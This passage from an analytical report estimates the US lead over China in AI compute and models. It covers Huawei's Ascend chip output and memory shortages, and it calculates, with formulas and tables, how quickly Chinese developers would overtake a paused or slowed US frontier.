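US compute has grown faster than Chinese compute. The five large US companies raised their share of world compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Since the world total grew 3.3-fold a year, their compute must have grown about 3.5-fold a year. China's share was 15 percent in 2024 by the AI Futures Project's estimate and is now 10 percent by Epoch AI's, which implies growth of about 2.7-fold a year. The Chinese rate is less certain because it is based on estimates made by different methods. Starting from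 Heim's estimate of 12 percent in spring 2025 gives about 2.9-fold instead.

As with models, the lead can be measured backward, using US growth in the formula, or forward, using Chinese growth.

| US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Months, world growth (3.3×) | Months, backward (US 3.5×) | Months, forward (China 2.7×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (single laboratories) | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 16 | 15 | 19 |
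| 6 | 18 | 17 | 22 |
| 7 | 20 | 19 | 24 |
| 9 | 22 | 21 | 27 |
| 12 (strict enforcement, 2027) | 25 | 24 | 30 |

For the ratios of six to nine found in late 2026, China is therefore about a year and a half behind looking back and about two years behind looking forward. The formula uses logarithms, so a large error in the ratio changes the result only modestly. Doubling the ratio from six to twelve adds seven or eight months.

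The forward column assumes that China can keep multiplying its compute by 2.7 every year, which requires either far more domestic chips or continued access to foreign ones. Electricity is unlikely to be the obstacle. Wang reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States has added.

The same column describes a complete halt to US chip purchases, under which Chinese compute would catch up in about two years. If a pause stopped only training, the ratio would instead rise by about 30 percent a year at the two countries' recent growth rates.

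### Why models lag by months

Chinese models trail by much less than a year and a half because compute is only one of the inputs to a model, and the others spread quickly. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. Over a year, efficiency therefore multiplies what a chip can achieve by about 2.8. If Chinese developers benefit from these gains as fast as US ones, the formula becomes:

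model lag in years = ln R / (ln g + ln 2.8)

For the 3.5-to-one ratio between individual laboratories, this gives a lag of almost seven months at US compute growth and a little over seven at Chinese growth. The average lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is also seven months. The match is partly luck, since a laboratory's total compute is only a rough guide to the size of its training runs and the halving time is uncertain. But the backward lag stays between five and eight months for halving times from five to fourteen months. So a compute lead of a year or more is compatible with the lags that Epoch AI and the US government's testers have found in models.

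Efficiency gains spread in several ways. The AI Futures Project points out that developers can learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it and reading papers about it, and that companies hire each other's researchers. According to CNAS, many people believe that DeepSeek's R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Chinese researchers also find efficiency gains of their own. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards methods that need less compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. The timing is consistent with the controls having caused the shift, but does not prove it.

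Matching a leading company takes less compute than leading does, because much of the leader's compute goes into ideas that fail. Suppose the leader spends nine units of compute on experiments for every unit in its final training run. A rival that already knows which ideas worked needs the final unit and perhaps one or two more to get the details right, so it could reach the same level with less than a third of the leader's compute.

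A country short of compute can also prioritize a few projects. Heim argued that export controls therefore affect an entire industry more than any single model. China can train a competitive model, but it has fewer companies at the frontier, trains fewer models at once and serves fewer users. Heim also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, but they did not on Epoch AI's index.

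US compute is spread across several rival companies and a very large number of customers. Epoch AI found that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. The cloud companies that own it also rent it to other businesses and use it for their own products.

The AI Futures Project described how China could narrow the US advantage by pooling its chips. In its scenario, a single Chinese project gathers 10 percent of the world's compute, two-thirds of China's total, while the largest US project has 15 to 20 percent. The US advantage is fivefold between the countries but only 1.5 to 2 times between their largest projects, and the formula then gives a model lag of two to four months. The group itself expected a lag of three to six months. The first objection Parrack considers to relying on the national ratio is that China might pool its compute while US companies cannot.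 So far, China's leading developers have remained separate companies.

The ratio between companies could also rise. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world has, and Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. If that raised the ratio from 3.5 to nine, with growth and efficiency unchanged, the model lag would lengthen from about seven months to about a year. After that, Epoch AI expects the laboratories' compute growth to depend more directly on how fast the world can produce chips, which could slow that growth.

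## How many AI chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together, these chips will have less than 4 percent of the compute of the chips Nvidia will make. How fast this share can grow determines whether China could catch up in compute during a pause without buying or renting foreign chips. The main limit now is a shortage of fast memory.

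### How an Ascend chip is made

Huawei designs its Ascend chips but relies on other companies to do most of the manufacturing. The core of the chip is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, prints many dies on a silicon wafer by projecting light through a patterned mask. The densest chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slower, costlier and riskier. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

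Some dies on every wafer have defects. If defects are spread evenly, with d defects per unit of area, the share of working dies (the yield) falls exponentially with the die's area A:

yield = e^(−dA)

The larger a chip is, the more likely it is to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those chips work, then at the same defect density only 12 percent of 800 square millimetre chips would work. Manufacturers can't print chips much larger than that. The 70 percent is an assumption, not a measurement of the yield at SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips.

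Yield probably explains why Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is weaker than its best chip of 2025, the 910C. Both have two logic dies, but Huawei shrank each die from about 665 square millimetres to 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, this would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. More dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get 3.3 times as many working dies from each wafer. Each 950 has a third less computing power than a 910C, but the chips from one wafer would still have about 2.2 times as much in total. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) says the weaker chip may be a sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in volume.

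Huawei's past chip output is poor evidence of how much SMIC can produce, because Huawei could also draw on its nearly three million dies from TSMC. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the older 910B by March 2026. Those chips contain 2.4 million dies (two in each 910C and one in each 910B), and TSMC could have made nearly all of them.

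The logic dies need a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking ordinary memory dies. In late 2024, before US controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. China's own producers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, are only beginning to make HBM in volume.

Finally, a packaging company mounts the logic dies and memory on a base with dense wiring. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, which Epoch AI considers a relative strength. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work. A failed package wastes good dies and scarce memory, and the loss grows as Huawei puts more silicon into each package to make up for SMIC's older process.

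### Why memory is the limit now

Huawei's 2026 product range reflects the shortage of HBM. Epoch AI estimates that half of the year's chips are 950PRs, which appear to use a slower type of memory that CXMT already makes in volume. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so it is best at processing a user's prompt, which needs more arithmetic than data transfer, and less suited to writing the answer. Huawei reserves the new HBM for the 950DT.

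| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The stockpile should run out during 2026. Huawei will then depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM and slower memory.

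If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as CXMT expands, but the gap in compute per gigabyte to grow to nine-fold, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much compute. Even with as much memory as Nvidia, Huawei would produce only a ninth as much compute in 2028. Huawei could put more logic into each chip, but SMIC's capacity might then become the main limit.

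### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts and later estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by up to a factor of four. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. It also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which thought Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei made 800,000. The early forecasts may have underestimated how much foreign memory Huawei could use.

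A Huawei 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an Nvidia H100, and a 950 to about half. Huawei's 800,000 chips in 2025 were therefore equivalent to at most about 610,000 H100s, and fewer if some were 910Bs. Its 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips.

The estimate that Huawei makes 4 to 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia, falling to 2 percent in 2027, comes from the high case in the Council on Foreign Relations article of 15 December 2025. That case doubles the article's main estimates of Huawei's production, which were already at the upper end of public forecasts, to show that even generous assumptions would not close the gap. In the median case, Huawei makes less than 3 percent as much compute as Nvidia, falling to 1 percent by 2027.

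The article argued against selling Nvidia's H200 to China, an argument that is easier to make if Huawei is weak. But its high case has turned out to be realistic. That case assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, which Epoch AI later estimated too. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, 1.5 million, is halfway between the article's two cases.

### Forecasts for 2027 and beyond

For the Council on Foreign Relations' cases, the H100-equivalents below use the same conversion rates.

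| Forecast | Year | Huawei chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 2026 | 1 million | 0.6 million | under 3% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 2026 | 2 million | 1.3 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | under 4% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 2027 | 2 million | 1 million | 1% |
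| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 2027 | 4 million | 2 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | not given | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| Epoch AI, large-scale smuggling of HBM | 2028 | not given | 11 million | 11% |
| Epoch AI, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 2030 | not given | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The estimates differ mostly because of their assumptions about memory. The Council on Foreign Relations chose round numbers of chips, while Epoch AI worked out how many chips the available memory could support. The Council's four million chips in 2027 is far more than Chinese HBM could support, so most of them would need slower or smuggled memory. Epoch AI's 1 percent leaves out every chip without HBM. With the 950PR included, Chinese memory could already support almost a million chips in 2026, equal to about 2 percent of Nvidia's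 compute. Huawei's published plans to 2029 don't include more chips of this kind, but the company could change them.

The percentages also depend on how many chips Nvidia makes. Two million H100-equivalents would be 2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2027 only if Nvidia made 100 million that year, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it to approach that number until 2028. Under Epoch AI's slower forecast, Huawei's output in the high case would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, so the percentage would not fall.

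Huawei's own roadmap is more ambitious, and in September 2026 the company brought it forward. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the 960DT, the training version, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 960DT is three quarters early, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will be twice as fast as expected in four-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that speeds up AI work.

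Huawei now aims for a sevenfold gain per chip over two generations, up from fourfold in its earlier plan. Some of that gain comes from this shift to low precision and may not count toward H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates mainly from eight-bit arithmetic. Somala and Bye took the faster roadmap into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) and still expected Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Nvidia's chips are improving too, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from five times in 2025.

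A roadmap also doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make. Peddie notes that the company admitted it could not meet demand. Huawei said its largest systems could connect up to a million processors, but a system of that size would use two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output.

Some analysts think single chips are the wrong thing to compare. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao argues that China can combine weaker chips into effective systems through better networks, shared memory and software. Huawei has made progress with this approach and plans to link 8,192 chips in one system this year, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, though distant chips have to share slower connections. Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI who will fill the vacuum* found that an earlier Huawei system, the CloudMatrix 384, used four times as much power as Nvidia's rack for the same throughput. China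 can accept the higher power use because its electricity is cheap and plentiful. But better systems only let Huawei make fuller use of the chips it has.

China's industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of investment planned over five years, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). That equals about 10 million H100s if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, or 5 million if it counts 8-bit ones. Either way, the target for China's total capacity in 2030 is less than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026 alone.

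### Ascend chips in use

Huawei's Horinger campus is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In November 2026 Cottier and Bye estimated that it was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. They counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings in satellite images, calculated how much computing equipment the units could cool, and worked out how many chips that equipment would contain.

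The 90 percent interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the capacity figure for that site is exact. Of the other Chinese sites Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Horinger will probably fall further behind the largest US site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after two more buildings open. But the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. If that continues, Horinger will have about 3 percent of the largest data centre's capacity in early 2028.

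Chinese companies are already serving users with Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said in December that the Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, but did not say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei's chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). The 950DT suits this work because generating answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth. At an assumed price of $20,000, it gives about as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

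DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart. The chips would provide about as much compute as Horinger has now. This one data centre would take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Training a frontier model on Ascend chips has proved harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* also attributes a delay to DeepSeek's next model to Huawei chips. One reason is that Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, which Nvidia has refined with the leading AI companies for years. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C achieved about 60 percent of an H100's performance, less than the 76 percent its specifications suggest.

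The best evidence on the other side is a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says the technical plausibility of this claim has to be checked. Even if the claim is true, it would not by itself establish that a frontier model can be trained on Chinese chips, because a model's size does not show how capable it is.

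Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer, was trained on banned US chips in Thailand, according to a White House statement cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the council, said China was becoming more reliant on US technology. For now, Chinese chip production mostly affects how many users Chinese companies can serve, but it would matter more for training if foreign chips became unavailable.

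### How long Chinese production would need

Epoch AI attributes about 80 percent of China's domestic production to Huawei, so scaling up Huawei's output to include other Chinese chipmakers gives about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Nvidia's 23 million are a rough stand-in for US additions, because Nvidia sells some of them abroad but US companies also install chips from Google and other makers. On these figures, the United States adds 21 times as much compute in a year as Chinese factories produce.

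If US purchases continue during a pause, the time Chinese production needs to match them is:

years = ln 21 / ln (Chinese growth ÷ US growth)

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, a factor of 2.1 a year. If that rate continues and Chinese production only doubles each year, China will never catch up.

If the US stopped buying chips, Chinese production would immediately exceed US additions, so it is more useful to ask when China's total compute would equal that of the United States. The US had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and another 23 million would bring it to 37 million by the end of 2026. At the national ratio of seven to one, China would then have about 5 million, and its factories would have to make the other 32 million to match the US.

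| Yearly growth of Chinese production | Basis for the rate | US purchases grow 2.1-fold a year: years to match them | US purchases stay at 2026 level: years to match them | US purchases stop: years to match US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Close to Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 with Chinese HBM only | never | never | 29 |
| 2-fold | Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 | never | 4.4 | 4 |
| 2.8-fold | Growth of chips with Chinese HBM, 2026 to 2028 | 11 | 3 | 2.9 |
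| 4-fold | Huawei's roadmap in full, plus 50% more chips each year | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Annual doubling seems the most reasonable of these rates if China's memory makers meet their expansion plans. The 2.8-fold rate starts from a very small number of chips and will be hard to sustain. The fourfold rate requires Huawei to deliver a sevenfold performance gain per chip in two years, all of it in eight-bit arithmetic.

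If Chinese chip production kept doubling and the US permanently stopped buying any AI chips, China would catch up in about four years. The earlier estimate of two years used the growth of all Chinese compute, including foreign chips. Catching up could take longer than four years, because Epoch AI's forecasts imply that production will barely grow until 2028 and then rise steeply, in which case China would catch up in 2031.

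A one-year halt would give up much less of the lead. If production doubled, China would make 2.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027, reducing the national ratio from seven to about five. If US companies kept buying instead, the ratio would rise to between eleven and twelve. These projections count only Chinese chips and do not subtract old chips that are retired.

The starting figures matter less than the growth rate. If the true ratio of US additions to Chinese production were 42 instead of 21, Chinese production that doubled every year would take only one more year to match a constant level of US purchases.

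### What would change the projection

A working Chinese EUV machine would let China make more powerful chips. If SMIC matched TSMC's transistor density, each die could do about twice as much, which equals one year of growth at a rate of one doubling per year. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce such machines until after 2030, and SMIC would still need enough memory for the better chips. In a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one of the AI 2027 forecasters gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, when China might have EUV machines and US companies might be short of electricity.

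More memory would have an earlier effect. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese producers could supply to it, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million. But the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. New kinds of models that need less memory bandwidth could also relieve the shortage, though they would help Nvidia as well.

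Looser export controls could add to China's compute fastest, because the chips already exist. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of compute that its own factories could not make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Only a small fraction of that number has arrived. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculated that the proposed relaxation would shrink the performance gap between controlled and freely exportable chips from 23.6-fold to 3.5-fold.

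Money and demand can't quickly replace the memory and lithography machines China is missing. Opponents of strict controls say that scarcity makes China build up its own industry faster, as Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues. Chinese suppliers did gain ground as access to Nvidia's chips narrowed, and held 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*.

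Export controls would matter even more if US companies stopped buying chips, because Nvidia would have to find other customers for most of its output. Just 5 percent of Nvidia's 2026 production would match everything Chinese factories make that year.

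## How quickly a paused lead would be overtaken

If US developers stopped at the level of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's record-setting model of November 2026, and Chinese developers kept up the frontier's usual pace, they would catch up in about ten months. This estimate is the capability gap divided by the assumed pace of Chinese progress. The pace is less certain than the gap, because Chinese developers have always had an advancing US frontier to follow and nobody has seen how fast they progress without one.

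### The formulas

Let D be the leader's lead in points on a capability scale, v the follower's speed and u the leader's speed, both in points a year. In a full pause the leader's speed is zero, so:

overtaking time = D / v

Under pacing the leader still advances, and the lead shrinks only by the difference between the two speeds:

overtaking time = D / (v − u), if u is lower than v

If u is equal to v or higher, the follower never catches up.

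The latest scores give a lead of 12 ECI points, between Fable 5.2 at 174 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 162. If Chinese developers gain 14 points a year:

full pause: 12 / 14 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months

half speed: 12 / (14 − 7) = 1.7 years, or about 21 months

Slowing to half speed for a year reduces the lead by seven points, as much as stopping completely for six months. The table shows how many months the follower would take to catch up at other combinations of speeds.

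| Leader's speed (points a year) | Slow follower (8.5) | Middle follower (14) | Fast follower (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full pause) | 17 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 3.5 (quarter speed) | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| 7 (half speed) | 96 | 21 | 10 |
| 10.5 (three-quarter speed) | never | 41 | 13 |
| 14 (the usual US pace) | never | never | 18 |

The slow speed is the trend scaling01 fitted to the whole Chinese frontier in July. The middle speed is the US pace since September 2024, and the fast speed is the US pace between April and November 2026. Moonshot gained almost five points in the 99 days between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, or about 17 points a year. Part of that gain may come from recalculated scores.

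The overtaking time grows very quickly as the leader's speed approaches the follower's. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would set the United States back perhaps 1 to 2 percent in the race with China. If that means 2 percent of its speed, and both sides would otherwise gain 14 points a year, China would take 43 years to close a 12-point lead.

In practice, nobody can set u directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, suggests controlling it through rules on how companies use their compute. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would measure the companies' best internal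 models on a scale such as the ECI, and the government would adjust the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow.

A single cut in compute may not slow AI progress permanently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In this model, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so progress runs at half speed only if compute grows at half its usual rate. US companies' compute has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and half that exponential rate would be 1.9-fold a year. A company that lost half its research compute once and then let it grow as before would fall about half a year behind its old path but return to its old speed.

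### Pauses of one month to two years

The next table shows the lead over China, in ECI points, that US developers would have at the end of a full pause. A minus sign means China would be ahead.

| Length of pause | Slow follower (8.5) | Middle follower (14) | Fast follower (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11.3 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 6 months | 7.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 12 months | 3.5 | −2 | −10 |
| 24 months | −5 | −16 | −32 |

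At the middle speed, a six-month pause would leave Western developers five points ahead, a gap Chinese developers would need another four months to close. A twelve-month pause would put Chinese developers two points ahead.

These figures are counted from 23 October 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot reached a score of 162. A pause that began on 5 December would start with a smaller lead, because Chinese developers have kept working since October, even if they have not released a stronger model.

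| | Slow follower | Middle follower | Fast follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese progress from 23 October to 5 December (points) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Overtaking time from 5 December (months) | 15.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Date on which China reaches 174 | March 2028 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The six weeks matter most against a fast follower. A six-month pause from 5 December would leave the United States more than three points ahead of a middle follower but almost two points behind a fast one.

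The lead is uncertain by a few points. A lead 2.5 points smaller or larger would change the overtaking time at the middle speed by two months. Counting unreleased models on both sides could add as much as two months.

### Whether reaching a known level is easier than setting it

US developers have already made the 12-point improvement that Chinese developers would need to catch up during a pause. Fable 5.2 would stay on sale, so Chinese developers could study what it does and try to match it. Once they had caught up, they would no longer have an example to follow.

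Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons to think that seeing one laboratory succeed helps others a great deal, because they then put in effort they would not have risked before. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories followed within months. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

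The training compute needed to match an existing model also falls very fast. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line to the training compute of the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median fall across score levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The paper's best guess for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

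Most earlier estimates are far lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also puts the fall at several-fold for the first stage of training, but warns against trusting the exact numbers. Much of the difference arises because the older estimates leave out later stages of training and gains from distillation, both of which help a follower.

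A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two wasteful US models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which were easy to match with less compute. The commenter withdrew the objection after a new calculation without them still showed the compute needed to reach a given score falling 16-fold a year by the median and 44-fold by the weighted average. The other objections are harder to answer. The yearly fall ranges from twofold at one score level to 30,000-fold at another, and newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the tests. Even so, both sides agreed that threefold a year is too low for a follower, and their forecasts for one DeepSeek model's score level were close, at roughly a 13-fold fall within a year.

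These rates can be turned into a waiting time. Suppose a leading US laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival, Chinese compute grows 2.7-fold a year, and the compute needed to match a given model falls 20-fold a year. The Chinese laboratory can then afford to match a new US model after:

ln 3.5 / (ln 2.7 + ln 20) = 0.31 years, or just under 4 months

Epoch AI assumes that training the model takes about three more months, which brings the total to about seven. That matches the average Chinese lag Epoch AI has measured, though the 20-fold estimate has a very wide interval. Seven months from the release of Fable 5.2 would be early June 2027, between the dates for the fast and middle followers.

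So there is little reason to expect the lack of an example to slow Chinese developers much before they reach 174. After that they would have to make new advances themselves, with less compute. By Parrack's conversion, a laboratory with 3.5 times less compute does research at a little over half the speed. If Chinese developers found efficiency gains at that reduced rate while their compute kept growing 2.7-fold a year, they would advance at about two-thirds of the usual US pace, or 9 points a year. At the middle speed, a two-year pause would then leave them about 11 points ahead of the paused US frontier, instead of the 16 in the table.

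### How much of the speed comes from distillation

Chinese developers have used US models on a very large scale. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an even larger campaign in September. The most valuable material is now the record of how a strong model works through a long task, rather than its finished answers, such as how it finds a fault in a large program, tests a repair and tries again after a failure. 祁 notes that the Chinese companies have not confirmed the details, so nobody outside them can say how much their models gained.

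The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* gives distillation the most weight, arguing that the steady lag of a few months fits a cycle in which Chinese companies copy each new US model and then release their own, and that without distillation the US lead might be far larger than seven months. But a steady lag has other possible causes. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed fairly constant because the gap in compute has. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* says distillation from Claude was clearly part of Kimi K3's success but "nothing close to the whole story".

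Experiments give a rough estimate of how much compute distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can save. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, they reached the same scores with several times less compute than usual on a set of science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on a set of mathematics problems. The savings are smaller across a broad range of tasks. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one of several methods that contributed. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but doubts that the reduction is as large as tenfold.

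A saving in compute can be converted into time. If Chinese compute grows 2.7-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, what Chinese developers can do with their chips grows about 7.6-fold a year. Losing a saving of k-fold therefore sets them back once by:

delay in years = ln k / ln 7.6

If distillation saves Chinese labs half their compute, losing it would delay them by four months. If it saves four-fifths, the delay would be nine and a half months. They would then overtake a paused lead in 14 to 20 months instead of ten, as if v had fallen from 14 points a year to between 7 and 10.

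A pause alone would not stop distillation, because companies could keep selling their existing models. The benefit would shrink gradually as the Chinese models' performance approached that of the models they were distilled from. In DeepSeek's experiment, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered 62 percent of the science questions correctly, against 72 percent for R1, and smaller models did worse. To close the remaining gap, Chinese developers would need other methods, including large-scale training by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute. The full delay of four to nine and a half months would follow only if US companies also blocked nearly all access to their models, which they are already trying to do without a pause.

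If distillation is the only uncertainty, a sensible range for v is therefore 7 to 14 points a year, and the upper half is more likely while US models remain available. The AI Futures Project expects a pause to slow China more. In August it put the raw US lead at four to eight months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. If both sides had been equally fast before the halt, these figures imply that Chinese developers would keep only a third to two-thirds of their speed. Today's 12 points would then last between 15 and 31 months. The group gave no calculation for its estimate, and its two figures may differ partly because the lead measures how long ago the United States was at China's current level, while the catch-up time measures how long China would need to reach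 the current US level.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if its government blocked both distillation and China's access to US chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures, and its figure assumes that US developers keep working at full speed. The paper also notes that a developer needs a minimum of compute to distil effectively, so restricting chips could also limit distillation.

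### Compute, the Chinese state and idle researchers

Scarce chips would slow Chinese developers whether or not US companies paused. 祁 expects the shortage to increasingly affect the later stages of training, because a model learning to act as an agent has to attempt the same kinds of task repeatedly in simulated software environments. If Chinese compute grew 1.6-fold a year, half its present rate, and efficiency gains kept arriving at the usual rate, the overtaking time would rise to 14 months. If efficiency gains also depended on compute, as in the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the overtaking time would double to 21 months.

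Looser export controls would help China catch up sooner, though by less than one might expect from the number of chips. The 600,000 or so Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add about 12 percent to the compute China should have at the end of 2026. By the conversion above, that is worth three weeks, and three million H200s would be worth almost three months. Both estimates assume that the new chips are spread among China's developers in the same way as its existing chips. A single developer that got most of them would gain far more.

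The Chinese state could produce that kind of concentration by pooling the country's chips, as it does in the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Why America wins*. If pooling tripled the leading Chinese developer's compute, it would save six and a half months, cutting the overtaking time from ten months to about four. In practice, overtaking would take longer, because the project would first have to bring together different kinds of chips in different places and then complete a training run. In the scenario, pooling starts in 2026 and is nearly finished by 2027, a pace the group considers generous to China.

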